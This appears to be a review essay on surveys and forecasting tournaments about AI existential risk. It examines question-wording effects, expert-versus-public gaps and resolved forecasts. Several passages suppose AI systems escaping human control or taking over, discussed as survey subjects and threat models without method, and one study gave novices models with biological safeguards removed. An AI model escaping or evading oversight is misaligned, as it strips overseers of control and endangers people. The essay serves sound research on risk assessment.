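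A small group could also have produced much of the correlation. About 9% of the participants were safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme that Field had attended. Their agreement that people overstate the risks averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale, against about 3.3 for everyone else. If they also scored two points higher on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.4, the differences between the two groups would produce a correlation of about −0.17 even if familiarity made no difference within either group. The correlation among the academics alone would be a better test.

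Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, and those who did may have had unusually strong views. Self-selection can greatly affect the results of surveys like this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending a Harvard event on the subject gave a median probability of about 50% to extinction or a similar disaster before the speakers began. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The two groups also differed in other ways, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

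### A vivid story that changed few minds

Field also ran an experiment that bears on the unfamiliarity explanation. Each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random:

- an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher
- an extract from "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy's warning about several new technologies
- an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid and emotional scenario set in the near future
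- a WIRED news article about AI that didn't mention extinction, for comparison

When participants rated the nine statements again afterwards, they were slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The vivid scenario had about the same effect as the news article. Participants found Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing.

If people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, reading an introduction to them should have reduced their scepticism at least a little. Field suggests instead that people hold robust worldviews and may be defensive about them. But a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a poor substitute for a body of research, so the result doesn't rule out unfamiliarity as the main reason.

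The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage. Their answers to the question about overstated risks had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on a five-point scale. With groups that small, comparing the final answers would reliably detect only differences of about one point or more. Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive, but it could still miss a shift of a quarter of a point.

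Some comments suggest that vividness put readers off. Asked what was implausible about the passage, one participant wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Others objected to extending a trend line into the future. In the laboratory experiments, imagining an event made students think it more likely, but experts who have already heard many AI failure stories may take drama as a reason for doubt.

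### Unexamined assumptions in 81 papers

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue in *AI going rogue?* that stories of AI escaping human control seem plausible mainly because the stories leave so much out. They searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and found 233 results. After they removed duplicates and papers not mainly about existential risk from AI, 81 remained, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one.

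Bareis and colleagues criticise the papers they reviewed on several grounds. Many authors measure AI against humans in games and benchmarks, then treat success in those narrow tasks as a sign of general ability. Quite a few link the loss of control to consciousness or self-awareness without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Many give dates or probabilities, which the reviewers think suggest more precision than the arguments justify. Hardly any discuss what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, politics and the companies that own the infrastructure. The reviewers conclude that these futures are speculative worries and that policymakers should not prioritise them.

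The best reply to Bareis and colleagues is that they searched journals, where the strongest arguments were least likely to be. Christiano's stories and Carlsmith's report first appeared online, and the reviewers note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. They chose journals because they expected peer review to ensure better arguments, and they acknowledge that their search missed some views in the field. Carlsmith's six premises don't require a conscious machine, and they cover several subjects that the reviewers found missing, including the cost of the systems, the incentives to build them and whether society corrects the damage.

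A bad argument for a conclusion is evidence that the conclusion is false only if a good argument would probably have turned up in the same search, and here one probably wouldn't have.

An unstated assumption doesn't always make a story much less likely. If a story depends on chip production continuing, and this is 95% likely, accounting for that assumption lowers the story's estimated probability by only a twentieth, though many such assumptions together could lower it a lot. Bareis and colleagues name many missing conditions but don't estimate how likely any of them is to fail. The same test applies to reassuring stories, which may depend on shortages of chips or money stopping AI before it becomes dangerous.

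Their questions are still useful to readers. A story that leaves out who owns the machines, who pays for the electricity or how governments respond has skipped steps where the failure could be stopped. If the author can fill those gaps without making the story much less likely, they have answered the criticism.

### What the public expects

News coverage often reduces expert opinion to one number, p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. That number doesn't show which failure story someone believes. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use it to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports two estimates that look comparable but describe different events. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of extinction at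 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) compared the expectations of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academics who worked on AI. Each person read 15 statements about possible developments, from a list of 71, and rated how likely each was to come true within ten years.

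Experts and the public rated statements about AI on a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen). The public gave higher ratings than the experts to the statements that AI will destroy humanity, that humans will no longer be able to control it and that it will make people lonely. The experts gave a higher rating to the statement that AI will favour certain groups of people, with an average of 67 compared with 13 for the public.

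Experts and the public still agreed about many of the statements, and their average ratings correlated at 0.73. Only about 25 experts rated any one statement, so the gap between the groups on a single statement could be partly due to chance. Many of the experts came from the researchers' professional networks, and 11 of them said they had only basic knowledge of AI.

Neither group clearly rated developments as more likely when they seemed riskier. The experts did tend to expect developments they considered useful, with a correlation of 0.35 across the 71 statements. This may be sound judgment, since companies try to build what people want, or it may be wishful thinking, which would lead experts to underrate failure stories. Researchers can check the experts' expectations against what happened once the ten-year deadline passes.

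American polls show that many people find extinction from AI believable but don't treat it as urgent. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. These answers are consistent if voters think extinction is far off or that politicians can't prevent it. It's also possible that voters said "likely" to express unease, and that few of the 27% would put the probability above one half.

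People seem to find extinction by AI less plausible when they compare it with other causes. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) estimated that 4% of American adults considered AI the most likely cause of human extinction, against 42% for nuclear war and 8% for a pandemic. That poll is three years older than Jain's, and opinions may have changed. Someone could also consider extinction by AI likely and still think nuclear war is a more likely cause.

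People respond more strongly to dangers that could affect their everyday lives. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, covering six themes, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children were rated most compelling, and those about existential risk least. In a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. The experts in the panel of 272, by contrast, most often chose weapons and concentration of power.

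The message test measured what might persuade someone to sign a petition, not what they believe will happen. A message about children and chatbots may move a parent who thinks a cyberattack is more likely. Trippenbach and colleagues were also looking for campaign messages, and their results depend partly on how well they wrote the three messages for each theme.

Comparisons between experts and the public would be more informative if both judged the same precisely defined events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes such a survey, which asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public about the same subjects, including the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population.

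### Stories that sound like films

Films could make an AI takeover seem more plausible by making it easy to picture, but they also associate it with killer robots and heroic rescues. Trippenbach and colleagues argue, without testing the claim, that these associations lead audiences to see takeover as a plot for superhero villains rather than a serious policy issue.

Some experts seem to reject the story because they associate it with films. When Field asked participants for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that AI would become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Field thinks that cartoonish versions of the danger, such as the *Terminator* films, are better known than the technical arguments, even among AI researchers. In the German survey, however, the public was more inclined than the experts to expect AI to destroy humanity. Films might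 explain that difference, but so might news coverage or distrust of technology companies.

An experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would write one failure story in two styles, as a film and as an accident report, keeping the steps identical, and ask different people how probable each version is. If readers gave the film version a lower probability, they would be penalising its style.

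Screenwriters choose plots for their drama, so a film is hardly evidence for or against the events it depicts. *The Terminator* is a poor reason to either believe in an AI takeover or dismiss one.

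## How question wording changes estimates of AI risk

If people give the same event a 5% chance under one description and a 15% chance under another, at least one of those estimates is off by 5 points or more. Some of the best-known estimates of AI risk fail this consistency test, which is only a minimum test because matching answers can still be wrong.

In January 2024, headlines said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The number came from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has tested more question wordings than most.

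### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the two later surveys. The 2022 survey had 738 participants, all recently published at one of two leading conferences. In 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran another in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods lists the results as "coming soon".

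The 2023 survey invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so worried researchers had no special reason to accept. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey. The median probability given to extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, both for the whole group and for people who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

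For several topics, the team wrote more than one version of a question and assigned them to respondents at random. Random groups of this size should have similar opinions on average, so a large gap between their answers probably comes from the wording.

### Every task or every job

In one version of the question, the researchers estimated when machines would be able to outdo people at every task, and in the other, at every occupation. In both versions, they were told to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. The table shows the year by which their combined forecast reached a 50% probability.

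| Survey | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in 2023 it was 69 years later.

Grace and her co-authors do not know why the occupation version produced later dates than the task version. Only the task version included the assumption that science continues without major disruption, but that difference explains the gap only if respondents expected disruptions severe enough to delay AI for decades. In the occupation version, people also answered other questions before the final one. They gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated.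 Someone who has just pictured such a job may well choose a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. This would resemble the unpacking effect in support theory.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

Researchers who were asked for a number of years also gave different forecasts from those who were asked for a probability. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave some respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. It gave the others three dates (10, 20 and 40 years away) and asked for a probability for each. The team fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

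In the 2023 survey, people asked to name years put a 50% chance on machines mastering every task within 17 years, while people asked to name probabilities reached 50% only at 34 years. A year earlier, Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, had reported the same 17-year gap, between 29 and 46 years. The gap may arise because the dates printed in the question suggest to people what range is sensible, though the surveys did not test this.

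Whichever wording is used, the 2023 survey shows that researchers had begun to expect such machines sooner. Even the longer 2023 estimate, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 estimate of 37 years, which combined both wordings. However, the survey does not establish whether researchers expected the machines around 2040 or around 2057.

### A narrower disaster that seemed likelier

In 2022 AI Impacts added two questions about extinction. The first was how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The second was how likely "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" was to cause the same outcome. The median answer was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control.

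Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction. Terrorists might also cause it using an AI that obeys them perfectly. The two medians therefore fit the pattern of a conjunction fallacy, as did the Istanbul forecasters' answers about Poland.

But each respondent saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Grace called the result "weirdly more" and thought it might be due to chance in who got which question, since only 149 people answered one and 162 the other. People also tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in responses can move the median from 5% to 10%.

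The result held in the 2023 survey, which had many more respondents. The table includes a version with a time limit, which was new that year. It also includes a question, given to almost all respondents, in which they divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level AI. The averages for the three extinction questions come from the paper's 2024 preprint, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues.

| What the 2023 question asked about | People | Median | Average | Gave 10% or more |
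|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Loss of control causes extinction or similar | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" outcome, one of five options | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

Mentioning loss of control in the question raised the average estimate by only about a fifth. The median doubled because the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose from 47% to 51%, crossing the halfway mark, so the doubling makes the effect look bigger than it is.

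The effect is small but probably real. In 2022 the averages differed by 4.8 points, and with so few respondents, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The 2023 gap of 3.2 points would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

Even so, the higher estimate may not reflect a fallacy. Some people may have taken "human inability to control" as given and estimated how likely extinction would be if control failed, which can properly be higher. Or the phrase may have reminded people of a danger they had overlooked, as the mention of Poland may have done in Istanbul. Asking the same people both questions would at least show how many contradict themselves.

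The last row of the table shows a larger discrepancy. The question used extinction as its example of an "extremely bad" outcome, so that category should be at least as probable as extinction. But its average was 9%, compared with 16.2% for extinction or similar. The two questions don't match exactly, since a respondent might not consider every permanent loss of human power extremely bad. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes, including good and neutral ones, may also have lowered the estimates for extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues describe the answers as mostly consistent, which is a fair description of the medians but less so of the averages.

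### One in twenty or one in fifteen million

The largest recorded wording effect in this field comes from a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey of the same sample, participants first read ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then estimated the chance of each disaster by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

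The two extinction estimates differ by a factor of 750,000, as Yarrow Bouchard points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). Whatever the true probability is, at least one estimate is wrong by a factor of about 870 (the square root of 750,000) or more.

The experiment can't show that people really believe the tiny number and that percentages inflate it, because it changed the unit and supplied examples at the same time. The answers may have been lowered by the examples as well as raised by the percentage scale. A better test would ask for percentages with the lightning example, and for odds with only everyday events as examples. Karger told 80,000 Hours, in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

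Grace argues in the FAQ that AI researchers' 5% probably wouldn't shrink in the same way. Someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant something tiny. But the same reasoning would have applied to the graduates, whose median was also 5%, and theirs shrank when the format changed.

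Grace also argues that people who think harder about AI should come across comparisons with other rare events and lower their estimates. In the survey, those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher estimates. This is some evidence that the estimates aren't high just because people haven't made those comparisons, although people may think a lot about AI risk because they already believe it is high. She is also right that the graduates' result is a single finding and that the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones.

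### The dispute over the expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and 1,400 members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

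The institute announced in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Bouchard objected that no option described less progress than the slow scenario. Bouchard argued that presenting so much progress as the minimum could raise people's idea of what was normal.

A report author replied that respondents had to choose the scenario "best matching" events, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it. Adding scenarios would also lengthen an already long survey, which lowers the quality of answers. Other questions on the panel allowed for very little progress. Some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

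The reply shows that pessimists about progress had an answer available, but not that the answer was informative. The question grouped people who expected AI to stall with people who expected it to do half of all day-long freelance software jobs, which would be a flaw however fast AI advances.

Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, added that the slow scenario received only 28%, so respondents evidently did not find it too ambitious for a minimum. Bouchard answered that nobody can detect a wording effect from one version of a question, just as nobody can detect a drug's effect without a control group. If the slow scenario had received 95%, a defender could have said that respondents were not swayed by the framing. Bouchard is right, because if the framing did raise expectations, it would produce a low figure for slow progress.

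A second problem emerged during the argument. The question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario when looking back from the end of 2030, not how probable each scenario was.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%. That is the best answer under a squared-error score, but an expert who predicts the most likely result would answer 10%. Readers want to know the expert's probability of rapid progress, which is 20%, and neither answer gives it.

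The institute chose this design so that the forecast could be scored, since people in 2030 can count the panel's votes even if they disagree about whether progress was rapid. After the criticism, it reworded its announcement of the results, *Introducing LEAP*, which now gives 23% as the share of the panel that the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The new wording doesn't correct the answers of forecasters who misread the question. One forecaster admitted to misreading it, and nobody knows how many others did.

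### Objections from people AI Impacts invited

Scientific American interviewed three researchers whom AI Impacts had invited to its 2023 survey. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam was the only one who took part, and he regretted it. He objected that the questions invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism". Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He thought they promoted the idea that AI threatens human existence, partly because respondents had to assume in some of them that machines will eventually outperform people at every task. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, and complained that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics.

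Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This reply justifies asking the question but doesn't address the complaint about how the survey asked it.

The survey's results weaken part of that complaint. The question that told people to assume such machines and then listed five outcomes produced the lowest average of the four questions, so the assumption did not obviously inflate the answers. Estimates were higher when the survey specified loss of control as the mechanism. Van Erven may be right that a vague question gets a vague answer, but specifying a mechanism introduces its own bias.

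Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and this objection is harder to answer. A researcher who had already worked out a probability would have less reason to change it when the wording changed.

### Which remedies help

Asking a question in several ways shows whether the wording affects the answers, and averaging the answers reduces the effect of any one wording. AI Impacts gives equal weight to the people who named years and the people who named probabilities, because it doesn't know which group is more accurate. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the task and occupation answers as well.

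The average of the answers to different wordings is never further from the truth than those answers are on average. If machines master every task 25 years after the 2023 survey, the 17-year and 34-year answers are off by 8 and 9 years, while their midpoint is off by only half a year. If it takes 10 years, the answers are off by 7 and 24 years and the midpoint by 15.5, which is also the average error from picking a wording at random.

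Averaging works badly for answers as far apart as the graduates' because the result depends heavily on the formula. The ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is about 2.5%. The geometric average, which differs from both answers by the same factor, is about 1 in 17,000, or roughly 430 times lower than the ordinary average.

A list of reference odds lets people express a chance of 1 in 10,000 as easily as 1 in 10. A fair list would spread its examples evenly over the whole range, and a careful researcher would try more than one list. Neither step would show which answers are more accurate, because nobody knows yet whether humans will go extinct by 2100.

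Surveys could also ask each person for the chance that AI causes extinction by any route, and then for the chance that it does so through loss of control, through misuse and through anything else. Software could point out when the separate chances don't add up to the total. The answers would then be consistent but not necessarily more accurate, because a person who gave 5% to the total and 10% to one route could fix the mismatch by raising the first number or lowering the second. Listing many routes can also push the total up, as it did for Tetlock's experts.

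There is better evidence about whether to ask people for values or for probabilities. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* asked people 36 forecasting questions in both formats. The results were considerably more consistent from one question to the next when the question fixed the probabilities and people supplied the values, as in the survey version that gave 17 years. Researchers could therefore identify skilled forecasters with fewer questions by using this format, but this doesn't establish that the format makes a given forecaster more accurate.

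To learn which wording gives more accurate forecasts, researchers have to compare wordings on events whose outcomes they know. AI Impacts has data for this test, because it asked about dozens of narrow tasks, such as folding laundry, using both wordings, and some of the predicted dates have passed.

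## Forecasting tournaments and surveys whose AI questions have resolved

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran to compare experts with superforecasters. They forecast disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, along with dozens of smaller developments that would resolve within a few years. Rose Hadshar's write-up of the AI forecasts, produced with the institute, gives totals of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But its table lists 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, so the two totals are probably swapped.

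Participants argued in teams and revised their forecasts over four stages. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other people's forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that by 2100 AI would cause human extinction or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion had barely changed either group's forecasts.

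### Too slow on AI, too fast on hydrogen

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

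| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups did badly. If the Olympiad result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Someone who said 50% would have scored 0.25.

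The experts did less badly, giving each result two to four times the probability the superforecasters did. All four results depended on the same general improvement in language models, so they are not independent. Multiplying the ratios as if they were gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, but the true ratio may be closer to that for a single result.

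The MATH result should have been less surprising by then. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier forecasting contest that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021, in which experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on the same test.

The tournament's forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts were further off both times. They may tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which would have made their forecasts more accurate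 on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the existing trend. The questions favored these rules, because many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but not enough to show an advantage over extending the trend. So on these questions, months of arguing about causes gave the participants no visible advantage over a method that ignores causes.

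### Accurate forecasters did not agree about extinction

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with that person's estimates of disaster by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This matters more for judging AI failure stories than the missed benchmarks do. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so the obvious substitute is to ask people who forecast well on resolved questions how likely they think it is. If the most accurate participants had clustered around 3%, or around 0.38%, readers would have had some reason to prefer that number. They didn't, so a good short-range record doesn't help readers choose between the two.

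Skill and belief could be connected even if this correlation doesn't show it. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, and a score based on 38 questions depends a lot on luck. If luck caused three-quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would show up as only 0.15.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If worried and unworried people make similar predictions for 2025, they will get similar scores on those questions, whichever group is right about 2100.

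Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, either. The group more worried about AI was less wrong on the four AI results in the table, but this compares only two groups, which differed in other ways. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* point out that 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that about half of the experts dropped out before the end. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so the experts who stayed may not represent their fields.

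The 2025 scoring found no tendency for the participants who best predicted events to give lower estimates of AI risk. Before any questions had resolved, there seemed to be a reason to trust the lower estimates, because the participants who best predicted one another's forecasts were less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters at this task gave AI extinction a median probability of 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts gave 0.24%. Hadshar suggested giving these low numbers extra weight if skill at predicting opinions goes with skill at predicting events. The superforecasters' advantage at predicting forecasts, however, came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

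The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, but some of the answers will provide almost no evidence about whether superforecasters or experts forecast better. Superforecasters gave a 0.01% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by then, and experts gave 0.35%. If it doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio in the superforecasters' favour will be 0.9999/0.9965, or about 1.003.

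Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result would favour the experts by nine to one, but only on the speed of AI progress.

To find more useful questions, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One side put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. The group searched for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most.

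### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, on what would happen by the end of 2025. A year is short enough for forecasters to get feedback while they still remember their reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results. Most respondents had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. They were also unusually worried about AI. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction.

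| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
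| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts were much better than the tournament's, partly because the forecasters had to look only a year ahead. Timing also helped make the FrontierMath forecast nearly perfect. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that o3's score of 24% already exceeded the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents had seen the jump and gave higher forecasts.

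The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and Epoch AI puts the true rate at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents who explained their answers expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

Forecasts of public concern were too high. A few people expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and some of them reasoned that job losses and fears about safety would make the public take notice. That causal story was coherent, but it hadn't come true by the end of the year.

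The survey's four remaining questions were the closest it came to the subject of danger. OpenAI rated its own models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise. Their median forecasts were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, so that question has no answer. The three forecasts get a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as saying 50% each time, though three questions are too few to measure skill.

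Epoch AI says the weapons forecasts were wrong mainly because respondents doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with basic training. Such help was enough for a "high" rating. Respondents were right that models would struggle to invent new kinds of threat.

A rating of this kind describes what a model might help somebody do. The survey had no questions about whether AI would hurt anyone, so there are no forecasts of actual harm to score, even though this group worried a great deal about catastrophe.

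Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it to take longer. As in the tournament, neither side of the larger argument was more accurate about the short term.

### Virologists on paper and novices in the laboratory

Biology is the one area where researchers have checked forecasts both of what AI knows and of how much it helps people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated when AI models would reach various levels of ability. Most participants expected that it would take until after 2030 for a model to match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting problems from virology experiments. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

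The virology test measures what a model can answer, not "uplift", the extra ability that AI gives a person. Epoch AI nevertheless cites what appears to be this study as a case of forecasters drastically underestimating uplift. When researchers measured uplift in a laboratory, forecasters had overestimated it.

The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks and all the materials they needed to try three procedures involved in making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless type of virus. Half of the novices could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters beforehand how many novices would complete all three procedures.

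| Median forecast of the share who succeed | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual percentages correspond to about five successes without AI and four with it. A trial with so few successes could easily miss a modest benefit from AI, but it rules out anything close to 27%. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the least accurate forecasts. They overestimated how well novices would do even without AI, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it is to learn. There were only 17 virologists, so their difference from the other forecasters might also be due to chance.

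The two biology studies also show how little a capability result can change people's estimates of harm. In the first, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026. AI did match them, yet Parry and colleagues' forecasters, who answered several months after o3's result, gave a median of 0.3% for almost the same kind of outbreak. They were a different group and may have disagreed with the first one all along. People may also overestimate how much a future result will change their estimates, and a test may seem less important once a model has passed it.

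Learning the laboratory result also had a small effect. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second time, 26 lowered their estimate of an outbreak, nine raised it and the other 30 did not change it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Mathematics, 24 years early

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. They expected solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, to come last. Grace and colleagues report that the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. Proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal came next to last, at 22 years.

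In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow, found by a large team of AI agents, as Live Science reported that month in "Why would you ruin your career?". A solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed in November, also with the help of AI. The researchers had predicted 27 years, and it took three. Their error was slightly larger than that, because AI Impacts counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could manage it within a year if it chose to, and this was probably true by 2025 or early 2026.

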